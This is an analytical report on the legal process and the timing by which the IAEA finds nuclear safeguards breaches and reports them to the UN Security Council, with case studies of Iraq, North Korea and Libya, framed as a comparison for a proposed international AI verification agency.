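# How long the IAEA takes to find a nuclear breach and report it to the Security Council, and whether an AI agency could be faster

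## How a suspected nuclear breach reaches the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. When a state breaks its inspection agreement with the IAEA, the agency can declare it in noncompliance and report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every country. This process has taken a few weeks in some cases and several years in others. A state can use the delay to build weapons. A proposed AI agency, an international body that would verify an agreement limiting AI development, would likewise have to find a breach and get governments to act on it before the forbidden work was finished.

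### Safeguards

The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member state without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement requires the state to declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declaration. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find there, review footage from surveillance cameras, place seals on equipment, and take samples that a laboratory can test for particles of enriched uranium.

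Inspectors have to establish that a state's declared nuclear material is still where it should be and that the state has no undeclared material. The second is much harder. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, that detecting work at a secret plant usually takes intelligence capabilities, which the IAEA lacks. Its staff rely on satellite images, scientific publications and information from governments. States can also sign an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Heinonen counts eight states whose breaches the IAEA's head has reported to its governing body, and none of them had an Additional Protocol in force at the time.

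### Who does what

Findlay (2015) points out in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that the name "the IAEA" covers several bodies with different jobs, and that officials and governments sometimes use it to blur who is responsible for what.

The Secretariat, the IAEA's staff, investigates suspected breaches. An inspector who finds that a plant's records do not match its stock will usually first ask the operator or a government official at the site. If the answer does not settle the matter, the inspector briefs a section head in Vienna, who passes the case up to the deputy director general in charge of safeguards. That official decides whether the case is credible enough to put before the Director General, who leads the Secretariat. The Director General can then call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital. According to Findlay, the IAEA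 prefers to settle cases quietly and at the lowest possible level, because this spares the state embarrassment over an innocent mistake and the IAEA embarrassment if its inspectors were wrong. The Secretariat can therefore hold evidence for some time before any government on the IAEA's governing body sees it.

The rules of procedure require the Director General to bring to the governing body "as a matter of urgency any fact which may require its intervention". Hibbs (2011), in *Reporting to the Board of Governors*, interprets these rules as still leaving the Director General largely free to decide what to report and when.

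Only the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can formally find a state in noncompliance. The General Conference, in which all members sit, elects 22 of the Board's members with regional balance in mind, and the outgoing Board designates the other 13, chiefly the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Governors represent their governments. The Board holds regular meetings in March, June, September and December and can call extra ones. Findlay found that in difficult cases it tends to ask the Director General for a new report at each regular meeting, so a case can move forward one step every three months even if nobody is trying to delay it.

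The Security Council can ignore the Board's report, issue a non-binding statement, or pass a resolution. Resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind all member states and can impose sanctions or authorise military force. The Board's own penalties are much weaker. It can cut off technical assistance, ask the state to return equipment, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership. Findlay reports that the Board has tended to avoid using these penalties, partly because the accused state might respond by leaving the IAEA.

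### "Shall" and "may"

Two texts govern the passage from evidence to the Council, and they do not match. The older is the IAEA Statute, the organisation's founding treaty, where Article XII.C sets out this sequence:

1. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board.
3. The Board calls on the state to remedy "forthwith" any noncompliance that it finds to have occurred.
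4. The Board "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state does not fully correct matters "within a reasonable time", the Board may apply its own penalties.

According to Findlay, the drafters intended the article for projects that the IAEA would run with member states, and governments only later read it as covering every safeguards agreement.

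The newer text is INFCIRC/153, the model on which the IAEA bases its safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under paragraph 18, the Board may call on a state to take an action without delay if it decides, on a report from the Director General, that the action is "essential and urgent" for verification. It may do so even while the state and the IAEA are still in formal dispute. Under paragraph 19, the Board "may make the reports" provided for in Article XII.C if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board must also give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

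Article XII.C requires the Board to report a breach once it has found one. Paragraph 19 of the model agreement lets the Board report a state when the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material was diverted, so the Board can report a state that shuts inspectors out without proving that it diverted any material.

Heinonen concludes that in practice reporting rests with the Board's discretion. Ford (2012), in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*, disagrees. He argues that the Statute required the IAEA to report Iran to the United Nations once it had declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and that the IAEA violated this founding treaty by waiting about two years. Ford has the plainer reading of the Statute's "shall". But even on his reading the Board keeps most of its control over timing, because Article XII.C sets no deadline for reporting to the Council and requires a report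 only after the Board has found a breach, which it does when enough of its members are ready to vote for a resolution. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, calls the Statute "charmingly naive" for assuming that states would deal with noncompliance quickly.

A suspected breach can also reach the Council through Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which obliges the IAEA to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence, whether or not anyone has established a breach. Findlay suggests that the Board could use this article when it strongly suspects a breach but lacks strong proof.

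Member states also disagree on what noncompliance is. Neither the Board nor the General Conference has tried to define it. The Secretariat's glossary describes it as a "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement", which Findlay rightly calls circular. The glossary adds examples that run from failing to declare nuclear material to obstructing inspectors, but sets no threshold for either. Counts of past cases differ too. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, in VCDNP (2022), counts six. Heinonen counts four in which the Board concluded that the state was noncompliant, and puts Romania and Libya in a separate group because they had corrected their breaches. Whether the Board should adopt a definition or make reporting automatic remains disputed. Without a definition, the Board is not obliged to vote by a given date, however much evidence there is.

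### Votes on the Board and in the Council

Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Under Article VI.E of the Statute, decisions require a majority of members present and voting, except on the budget and any other question the Board has reserved for a two-thirds majority. Two-thirds of the members (24 of 35) must be present. Under the usual United Nations convention, members that abstain do not count as voting, so a resolution can pass even when a large part of the Board abstains.

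Governors prefer consensus to voting, a habit that diplomats call the "Spirit of Vienna". Findlay observes that they vote on a resolution only when consensus is plainly out of reach. A small group of states therefore cannot block a finding, but it can delay one for as long as the others think its agreement is worth waiting for. Consensus has become rarer. The Board's 1991 resolution against Iraq received 31 votes in favour. Its first resolution finding Iran in noncompliance, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), received 22, with one against and 12 abstentions.

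That 2005 resolution also shows that the Board can find noncompliance and report it to the Security Council at different times, though Article XII.C presents these as a single step. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005 but did not ask the Director General to report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. It separated the steps again two decades later, finding Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025 and, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), passing the resolution to report it in September 2026. The later step is usually called "referral". Findlay notes that the IAEA's lawyers dislike the word because the Board remains responsible for the case after reporting it. The Statute uses only "report", but "referral" is a convenient name for the decision.

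Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council resolution of substance needs nine votes out of fifteen and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Board's September 2026 resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, and that Russia and China voted against it. In the Council, either of them could have blocked a resolution alone. The veto can also affect how quickly the Board refers a case, since Findlay suggests that governors may prefer to keep a case themselves rather than send it to a Council that one permanent member can block.

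### Measuring the delay

Three intervals, counted in days, measure how fast a case moves. Time to finding runs from when the Secretariat first has evidence of a breach to when the Board finds noncompliance. Time to referral runs from that finding to the Board's decision to report the state to the Council, and is zero when one resolution does both. Council time runs from the referral to the Council's first resolution on the matter. The first sanctions need a separate count, because the Council's first resolution may only make demands.

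The later intervals are easy to measure because the dates of resolutions are on record. The date of the first evidence is harder to establish. A foreign intelligence service may know about a hidden plant long before it tells the IAEA, and inspectors may hold an odd measurement for months before they understand it. Measuring from the first evidence in the Secretariat's hands includes the time the Secretariat spent investigating and negotiating. Measuring from the Director General's later written report to the Board would leave that time out. Neither measure includes the period in which the IAEA could not have acted because it knew nothing, so a short time to finding does not mean that the IAEA caught the breach early.

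### Iraq in 1991

Iraq was the first state that the Board found in noncompliance, and its case shows how much the starting date matters. On 3 April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and asked the Director General, then Hans Blix, to carry out immediate inspections. The preamble cited "reports in the hands of Member States" that Iraq had sought material for nuclear weapons, so governments already had evidence. The Council gave the task to Blix personally rather than to the IAEA. According to Findlay, it hoped to keep the Board out because Iraq held a seat there and the United States feared that Iraq and its supporters would disrupt decisions.

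The Director General's chronology, IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), records that Iraq declared on 18 April that it had nothing to report. Nine days later, after a query from the head of the inspection team, Iraq sent a list of nuclear materials and facilities. The first inspection, from 14 to 22 May, mainly checked that list. During the second, which began on 22 June, Iraqi officials refused inspectors access at two sites and removed material after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved. Photographs supported a strong suspicion that the material came from undeclared uranium enrichment, the process that can produce the explosive material for a bomb. By the end of that inspection, the team had concluded that Iraq was running a secret enrichment programme. On 7 July Iraq admitted this and disclosed work on four enrichment methods.

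Blix reported to the Board that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. On 18 July the Board agreed and, in the same resolution, reported Iraq to the Council, so no time passed between the finding and the referral. The vote was 31 to one, with Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstaining. Iraq cast the only vote against, which would have blocked the resolution if the Board had required consensus.

| Possible starting point | Date in 1991 | Days to the finding of 18 July |
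|---|---|---|
| The Council orders inspections | 3 April | 106 |
| The first inspection begins | 14 May | 65 |
| Inspectors see material at a site that Iraq then bars them from inspecting | 28 June | 20 |
| Iraq admits a secret enrichment programme | 7 July | 11 |
| The Director General reports noncompliance to the Board | 16 July | 2 |

The 28 June entry best fits the definition of time to finding because it is the earliest dated evidence of a breach that the Secretariat gathered itself. Counting from then to the Board's resolution on 18 July gives 20 days for Iraq. Sources disagree on some of the dates. Findlay dates Resolution 687 to 8 April, the Director General's report to 11 July and the Board's resolution to 15 July, which would make the last step four days instead of two. The IAEA's chronology dates Resolution 687 to 3 April and the Board's resolution to 18 July, and Heinonen dates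 the report to 16 July. The IAEA's chronology is the better source for the dates of its own meetings.

The Board needed only two days because others had already settled the questions it would normally have debated. The Council had treated Iraq as a violator since April and had ordered inspections far more intrusive than the safeguards agreement allowed. All five permanent members sponsored the Board's resolution. Iraq's confession had also removed most of the technical doubt, and it is impossible to tell from one example how much of the speed was due to the confession and how much to the Council. Either way, the Board was confirming an existing conclusion, and its members did not have to worry about what the Council might do with the case.

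The time from referral to Council action is also a poor measure in Iraq's case, because the Council was already acting against Iraq on other grounds. The Council's next resolution on Iraq's nuclear programme, Resolution 707, came on 15 August 1991, 28 days after the referral. It demanded that Iraq halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry. But the resolution's main charge was that Iraq had breached the Council's own ceasefire terms, set out in Resolution 687, and the Council would quite possibly have passed it without a vote by the IAEA Board. The Council had already imposed sanctions on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

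## North Korea, 1992 to 2006

The North Korean case began with the IAEA's ordinary inspections, whereas in Iraq the Security Council had ordered inspections before the Board voted on anything. The Board had to decide for itself whether North Korea, which denied any wrongdoing, had broken its safeguards agreement. A little over ten months after inspectors first arrived, the Board found that it had and reported North Korea to the Council in the same resolution. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme thirteen and a half years later.

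### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but the agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015) describes a widespread assumption that North Korea had been using the time for work it did not want inspectors to see. The IAEA Board expected trouble too. In September 1991 it pressed North Korea to conclude the agreement, and in February 1992 it reaffirmed the IAEA's right to make special inspections. These go beyond routine inspections, and the IAEA may request them when a state's information is inadequate.

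On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its initial declaration of nuclear material and installations. The declaration included a small experimental reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear research centre and a nearly finished plant there, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The plant was for reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel and separating out the plutonium, a material for bombs. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there once, in 1990, using damaged rods from the reactor, and had obtained a small quantity of plutonium.

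Findlay writes that North Korea's declaration left out both the plutonium and the plant, but Blix told the Security Council in April 1993 that the declaration listed both (IAEA 1993). Blix had received the declaration and visited the plant in May 1992, so his account is more reliable. If he was right, the dispute was over how much plutonium North Korea had made and when, which is harder to prove than the existence of a hidden plant.

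### How the samples gave the breach away

The first inspection ran from 25 May to 7 June 1992. On visits that summer, inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste left from reprocessing.

A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and the mix of plutonium isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) depends on how long the fuel stayed inside. Reprocessing separates the fuel into a plutonium product and a liquid waste that still contains traces of plutonium. If the product and waste come from the same batch of fuel, their plutonium should have the same isotope mix, and that mix should fit the operator's records of how long the fuel was in the reactor. A laboratory can therefore check a state's account of its reprocessing even if no inspector observed it.

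The check did not support North Korea's account. "Apparent inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992", according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which Blix later sent to all members. Isotopes in the waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and isotopes in the plutonium pointed to waste that it had not shown to anyone. Together the results suggested several rounds of reprocessing, not one. Blix compared the declared plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said that there should be two more gloves somewhere.

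The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. Blix told the Council that it might be grams or kilograms. A few grams would have meant a false entry in a report, but several kilograms might have been enough for a weapon. Heinonen's paper for UNIDIR gives about 8 kilograms as the amount of plutonium from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb.

The waste could help narrow this down. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which a state can keep only in purpose-built stores. So the IAEA started looking for the stores.

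### Why the IAEA kept offering North Korea chances

Rather than accuse North Korea in July, the IAEA took more samples, asked for operating records, and asked to see two sites at Yongbyon that a third party had linked to nuclear waste. North Korea allowed short visits on 11 and 14 September 1992. One site was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, officials saw what looked like a one-storey building containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Findlay adds that during the September inspection North Korea denied some inspectors access to facilities and blocked their direct contact with Vienna.

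In the autumn, new satellite pictures showed more evidence of concealment at Yongbyon. Another site, laid out like a waste store, was being covered with earth. The road to it was gone, and there were newly planted trees and shrubs. Blix said the layout closely resembled a waste site near Baghdad that his inspectors already knew.

At talks in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December, Blix told North Korea's minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, that the IAEA needed to revisit the building, see the buried site, and take samples at both. Choi's side answered that sampling would not be "normal" on such a visit, but did not refuse. Senior IAEA officials went to Pyongyang in January 1993 and warned that without access they could not rule out undeclared plutonium. North Korea then refused outright, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party.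 A sixth inspection team held nearly two weeks of discussions there and came back without an explanation. On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection.

By then the IAEA had spent between six and seven months making polite requests. One reason was that mismatches usually have innocent causes. Blix told the Council that states make many mistakes in their reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up, as it had cleared up some smaller ones in North Korea. Findlay suggests that the IAEA may also have allowed for ignorance, since North Korea was isolated and dealing with inspectors for the first time. The "every reasonable opportunity" clause in the safeguards agreement was another reason for patience.

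Blix also wanted to avoid demanding a special inspection, the one stronger tool he had. The IAEA had never demanded one at a site that a state had not declared, and he thought an informal visit would be "less dramatic" and easier for North Korea to accept. Choi had already invited IAEA officials to see sites whether or not they were on the declaration. North Korea also kept offering alternatives. When it would not receive senior officials in November, it proposed a meeting in Vienna, and when it turned down the special inspection, it offered to send experts. An agency that must be able to show it gave a state every chance will find such offers hard to decline.

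The delay was harmful because North Korea was burying one of the suspected sites during the talks. But an earlier demand might well have failed in Vienna. According to Findlay, Brazil, China, India and Russia opposed a compulsory special inspection even in February 1993, when Blix could point to months of unanswered questions. In the autumn of 1992 he would have had much less to show them.

### American satellite pictures before the Board

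Choi brought a delegation to Vienna for the weekend of 20 and 21 February 1993 and offered no access to either site. On 22 February Blix took the matter to the Board, which met in closed session because the evidence included confidential safeguards data. Experts from the Secretariat went through the sample results and showed the governors the satellite pictures. Findlay says the pictures were American and that no government's intelligence had gone before the Board until then. One picture showed a trench running from the Radiochemical Laboratory to an underground waste tank. North Korea's ambassador, who also saw the pictures, called them fake.

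Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's head of external relations and later its Director General, called the session a "quiet milestone" because the use of intelligence became much more routine afterwards. The IAEA's own samples had shown that undeclared waste probably existed but could not show where it was. The pictures gave Blix two exact places where he could ask to look for it.

Relying on one government's pictures also gave North Korea its main argument. In its statement of 12 March, reproduced in the IAEA's formal report, the government called the United States a hostile party and accused it of fabricating the intelligence. It argued that accepting the inspection would legitimise espionage, with Washington demanding "one military site today and another tomorrow". The IAEA answered that its own samples had first cast doubt on the declaration and that it could not then ignore what it knew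 about the two sites. It also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets. The sequence of events supports the IAEA, since its laboratory results had begun to conflict with the declaration in July, before its officials visited any suspected waste site. But North Korea had a real grievance about the source, because the IAEA had no independent satellite pictures to compare with the American ones.

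On 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote, deciding that access to the two sites and to further information was "essential and urgent", the test in paragraph 18 of the model agreement. It told Blix to report back within a month. The Board left out the word "noncompliance", which may have helped the doubters accept the resolution. The IAEA's text gives 25 February as the day of adoption and 26 February as the date of the document. Findlay uses the later date, as did Blix in a letter to Choi.

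The resolution made the Board's next decision much simpler. Governors had been looking at isotope ratios that pointed to an unknown amount of plutonium, but now they only had to decide whether North Korea had let inspectors into two named places.

### The finding of 1 April 1993

North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors. The United States and South Korea had resumed their yearly Team Spirit military exercise, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". Two days later it announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal takes effect three months after notice, so Blix replied that the safeguards agreement still applied. The Board met on 18 March and again called for access, still without a vote. The next day Blix warned North Korea that unless it allowed access, he would have to report noncompliance at the end of the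 month.

He did so on 31 March. The formal report gives that date, as does a British minister's answer in Hansard (1993), the record of the UK Parliament. A later IAEA report to the General Conference, *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), puts it a day earlier.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in noncompliance and decided to report it to the Security Council. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The vote was 28 to two, with China and Libya against and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstaining. The resolution cited both the Statute and the safeguards agreement as grounds for reporting, and Findlay thinks the Board was probably "covering all bases".

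Blix's report based the charge on North Korea's refusal of access, citing the articles on cooperation, special inspections and the ordinary inspections that North Korea had also stopped accepting in March. Neither Blix nor the Board claimed to know that North Korea had hidden plutonium, so the Board could vote without settling how much was missing. North Korea could not use arbitration to delay the case either, because the agreement allows it for most disputes but not for those over a finding that the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has not been diverted.

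The IAEA took 311 days to reach its finding, counting from the first day of the first inspection. That slightly overstates the time, because the inconsistencies emerged only in July 1992. The IAEA does not give the exact day, so counting from July gives a range of 244 to 274 days, but the 311-day figure has an exact starting date.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First inspection to request for a special inspection | 25 May 1992 to 9 February 1993 | 260 |
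| Request to the Board's demand for access | 9 to 25 February 1993 | 16 |
| Demand for access to finding | 25 February to 1 April 1993 | 35 |
| Finding to referral | 1 April 1993 | 0 |
| Referral to the Council's first resolution | 1 April to 11 May 1993 | 40 |

The Secretariat's inspections and negotiations took 260 of the 311 days. After Blix made his formal request, the Board took the remaining 51 days, meeting three times and passing three resolutions.

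### What the Council did in 1993

Blix told the Council's members on 6 April that when a state resisted inspection, "the backing of the Security Council is required". Two days later the Council's president read a short statement to the media. The statement, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1993), expressed concern at "the situation which has arisen" and encouraged the IAEA to continue its consultations with North Korea, but did not mention noncompliance.

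More than a month of negotiation followed. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called upon North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement, asked Blix to go on consulting, and urged other states to encourage a positive response. It set no deadline and threatened no penalty. Findlay attributes the mild wording to China, which opposed any outright demand that North Korea return to compliance. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 825 (1993)*, 1993). China had been easily outvoted when it opposed North Korea's referral on the Board, but it had a veto on the Council, so the other members had to write a text that it would let through.

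The resolution changed little at Yongbyon. On 11 June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. It then claimed a special status in which inspectors could keep cameras and seals working but could not carry out full inspections. At talks in Pyongyang in September, its delegation demanded that the IAEA apologise, cancel its resolutions and discipline the responsible staff. That autumn, large majorities in the IAEA's General Conference and the UN General Assembly urged North Korea to cooperate, also with little effect. In December, Blix told the Board that safeguards in North Korea no longer gave any meaningful assurance, even about the plants it had declared.

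### The fuel rods of 1994

The most damaging loss of evidence came the following spring. North Korea maintained that its experimental reactor still held its first load of fuel. If that was false, it might have secretly reprocessed an earlier load. Inspectors could test this by setting aside particular rods as they came out of the reactor and measuring them later. The IAEA had told North Korea in February 1993 exactly what this would involve.

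The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) gives the dates of the refuelling dispute. On 19 April 1994 North Korea announced that it would soon refuel the reactor, and on 12 May it told the IAEA that the work had already started. Inspectors asked it to stop until they had arranged the measurements, and it refused. Talks from 25 to 27 May failed, and by then the IAEA estimated that the measurements would be impossible within days. On 30 May the president of the Security Council issued a statement strongly urging North Korea to keep them possible. Early in June Blix reported that they no longer were and that the situation was irreversible.

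The Council had responded 18 days after the IAEA learned that the work was under way, which was quick by diplomatic standards but too slow to save the evidence. The Board adopted its resolution on 10 June, 29 days after the notice. It found that North Korea was continuing "to widen its non-compliance", suspended the IAEA's technical assistance except in medicine, and again reported to the Security Council. A faster vote might not have helped, because North Korea had known for more than a year what the inspectors wanted and neither body could make it stop unloading fuel.

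North Korea withdrew from the IAEA on 13 June, though its safeguards agreement remained in force. It also seemed ready to expel the inspectors, but softened its position after personal contact between its president and former US president Jimmy Carter. The inspectors stayed at Yongbyon.

### From the Agreed Framework to the first sanctions

In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and related plants and to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return it would receive fuel oil and modern power reactors of a different type, and the two countries would move towards normal relations. The IAEA would monitor the freeze. North Korea did not have to return to full compliance until a significant part of the new reactors was complete, but it had to do so before the key nuclear components arrived.

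This arrangement postponed the questions that had started the case. ElBaradei complained that it put North Korea in "an automatic state of noncompliance". The IAEA held technical talks with North Korea until November 2001 without settling where the missing waste was or how much plutonium had gone with it. But the freeze kept inspectors at Yongbyon for eight years, which no Board or Council resolution had achieved.

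The 1994 Agreed Framework broke down in October 2002, when the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of secret uranium enrichment and announced that North Korea had admitted it. In December North Korea asked the inspectors to leave, and in January 2003 it declared its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty complete. On 12 February 2003 the Board adopted a resolution that found North Korea "further in non-compliance" and reported it to the Security Council. This is usually counted as the second referral, although the Board had also sent the Council its resolutions of March and June 1994. The 2003 resolution opened a new stage because North Korea now claimed to have left the treaty.

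Findlay recounts that the Council could not agree on a course of action, and the main diplomacy moved to talks among North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. The Secretariat sent the Board no separate reports on North Korea from 2002 to 2006. On 9 October 2006 North Korea announced that it had carried out an underground nuclear test. On 14 October the Council adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea take back its withdrawal from the treaty and accept IAEA safeguards.

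The Council imposed sanctions 1,340 days after the February 2003 referral and 4,944 days after the original one, but only five days after the nuclear test that prompted them. The IAEA has no means of detecting nuclear tests, and the Director General sent the Board no noncompliance report on this one.

### Whether this counts as fast

Findlay thinks that the case moved quickly, and the evidence supports him for the stages that the IAEA controlled. The Board was dealing with noncompliance less than a year after the safeguards agreement entered into force. Inspectors started with a declaration that admitted to some plutonium. North Korea was a closed country and controlled their access, but within about two months they had laboratory results that contradicted the declaration. Although the Board had no precedent for enforcing a special inspection, it made a finding 51 days after Blix's request.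 North Korea probably shortened the process, because its notice of withdrawal made the case look urgent and its flat refusal gave the governors little to debate.

The figure of 311 days understates the delay in one respect, because North Korea had done the forbidden work before any inspector arrived. It said it had separated plutonium in 1990, and it put off inspections for more than four years beyond the treaty's deadline. Even an immediate finding in July 1992 would have come after the plutonium was made. At most, it could have gotten inspectors to the waste sites before North Korea buried one of them.

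Enforcement was very slow. Forty days after the Board's finding, the Security Council adopted Resolution 825, but for more than thirteen years after the finding it imposed no penalty on North Korea for refusing the special inspection. The wait for sanctions is the better measure of what the referral achieved. Earlier sanctions might not have worked either, because North Korea repeatedly said that it would not give in to pressure, and it stopped the reactor in 1994 under a bargain with the United States.

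## Libya in 2004, and smaller breaches by states that cooperated

Unlike North Korea, which denied any breach, Libya announced its own. On 19 December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, declared that Libya would give up its weapons of mass destruction programmes, including nuclear work that IAEA inspectors had not found. The Board found Libya in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council 82 days later, about a quarter of the time the North Korean finding took. But the 82 days are counted from Libya's announcement, and by then it had been trying to enrich uranium, on and off, for about twenty years.

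### Two decades of undeclared work

The IAEA's final report on the case, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), relies heavily on Libya's own account of the history. Libya's safeguards agreement entered into force in July 1980, when its declared programme consisted of a research reactor and a small test assembly at the Tajura research centre. Soon afterwards, Libya began enrichment work with the help of a foreign expert, who was developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium atoms useful in a bomb from the heavier ones. According to Libya, he had not produced a working centrifuge when he left in 1992.

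Libya's other source was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran an illicit network trading in nuclear technology. Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but the Libyans decided it was beyond their means. They bought information from him around 1990, thought they had overpaid, and tried again in 1995. The network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and Libya had one running by October 2000. It then ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model and later raised the order to 10,000. Parts arrived in large quantities from December 2002, but the rotating parts never came. Around the end of 2001 the network also supplied documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

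Libya's unreported uranium imports began in 1985, about eighteen years before the announcement. That is about eighty times as long as the IAEA took to reach a finding after Libya confessed. Between 1984 and 1990, at the declared Tajura site, Libya secretly irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the reactor, processed some of them in the laboratory next door, and separated a little plutonium. The samples weighed only grams, and safeguards are poor at detecting work on that scale. The centrifuge project was much larger, but Libya had not declared it and had no Additional Protocol.

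Libya said it had never enriched uranium, and the IAEA concluded that the country could not have designed or made weapon components. Libya was held back by a shortage of skills and an incomplete delivery rather than by inspectors.

### Who would remove the equipment

Libya negotiated its renunciation in secret with Britain and the United States. Their specialists visited more than ten Libyan sites, including an early-stage enrichment plant, before the IAEA knew of the talks. Findlay writes that ElBaradei, by then Director General, got wind of "something askew" at a meeting in the British embassy in Vienna in May 2003. He learned the facts only when Libya made them public. The 82 days therefore leave out the months when two governments on the Board had evidence of a breach but the Secretariat did not.

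A Libyan delegation of about 20 officials briefed ElBaradei in Vienna on 20 December. The next day he met American and British intelligence officers at his home and berated their governments for keeping the breach from the IAEA. He reported to the Board on 22 December, then visited Libya from 27 to 29 December with technical and legal experts, who saw nine sites. Libya agreed to sign an Additional Protocol and to act in the meantime as if it were in force.

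The United States and Britain had planned to ship the most sensitive material, equipment and weapon designs to the United States and examine them there without the IAEA. Libya insisted on a role for the IAEA, apparently because it trusted a multilateral body. When ElBaradei saw press reports that American and British officials were about to fly to Tripoli to begin the removal, he telephoned the British ambassador, Peter Jenkins. He warned that he would tell the Board that British and American interference was preventing him from doing his job. On 19 January 2004 he agreed with John Bolton, an undersecretary at the US State Department, that inspectors would finish measuring and sampling before the two governments took the equipment away.

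The dispute was partly about who had authority over the work, but the evidence also depended on whether inspectors examined the equipment before it left Libya. Under the agreement, the equipment stayed under IAEA seal and in the agency's legal custody until inspectors had checked Libya's account. Samples showed particles of enriched uranium on some of the centrifuge equipment, although Libya said it had not enriched any, and in August 2004 the IAEA was still trying to explain them. If the equipment had left before inspectors examined it, they would have found it harder to tell whether the particles came from Libya, from the supplier or from later handling.

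A team including centrifuge and nuclear weapons specialists worked in Libya from 20 to 29 January. On 20 February ElBaradei sent the Board a report listing unreported imports of uranium, work to convert it into other forms, the plutonium experiments, and several facilities whose designs Libya had never submitted. He concluded that Libya had been "in breach of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement, but avoided the word "noncompliance". Findlay explains that in 2003, after the word had become highly contentious, the Secretariat took legal advice and decided to leave its use to the Board.

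The Board used it on 10 March, 81 days after the briefing in Vienna. The Secretariat took 62 of those days to check Libya's account and report on it, and the Board took the other 19. The Board could have voted in December based on Libya's admission, but it would have had to do so before anyone had checked that admission.

### "For information purposes only"

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, forwarded the full text of the Board's resolution to the Security Council in his *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General* (2004). In a single paragraph, the Board found that Libya's past failures "constituted non-compliance", asked the Director General to report the matter to the Council "for information purposes only", and commended Libya for correcting those failures. The finding and the referral therefore came on the same day.

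The Statute requires the Board to report a breach even if the state has admitted it and begun to correct it. By using this formula, the Board could follow the Statute while telling the Council that it saw no need for action. Findlay notes that the formula appears in no legal document. Libya wanted it as an assurance that no Council member would use the referral as grounds for military action, since the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq the year before. Other governments hoped that lenient treatment would encourage states such as Iran to cooperate.

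The formula gave Libya no legal protection. The UN Charter lets the Council decide for itself whether a situation threatens international peace, and the Board has no power to limit that decision. Any Council member could therefore have proposed sanctions on Libya the next day. Libya was safe for political reasons. The five permanent members of the Council always have seats on the Board, and Findlay infers that they at least acquiesced in the wording. The Council's elected members had no say in the wording unless they also sat on the Board.

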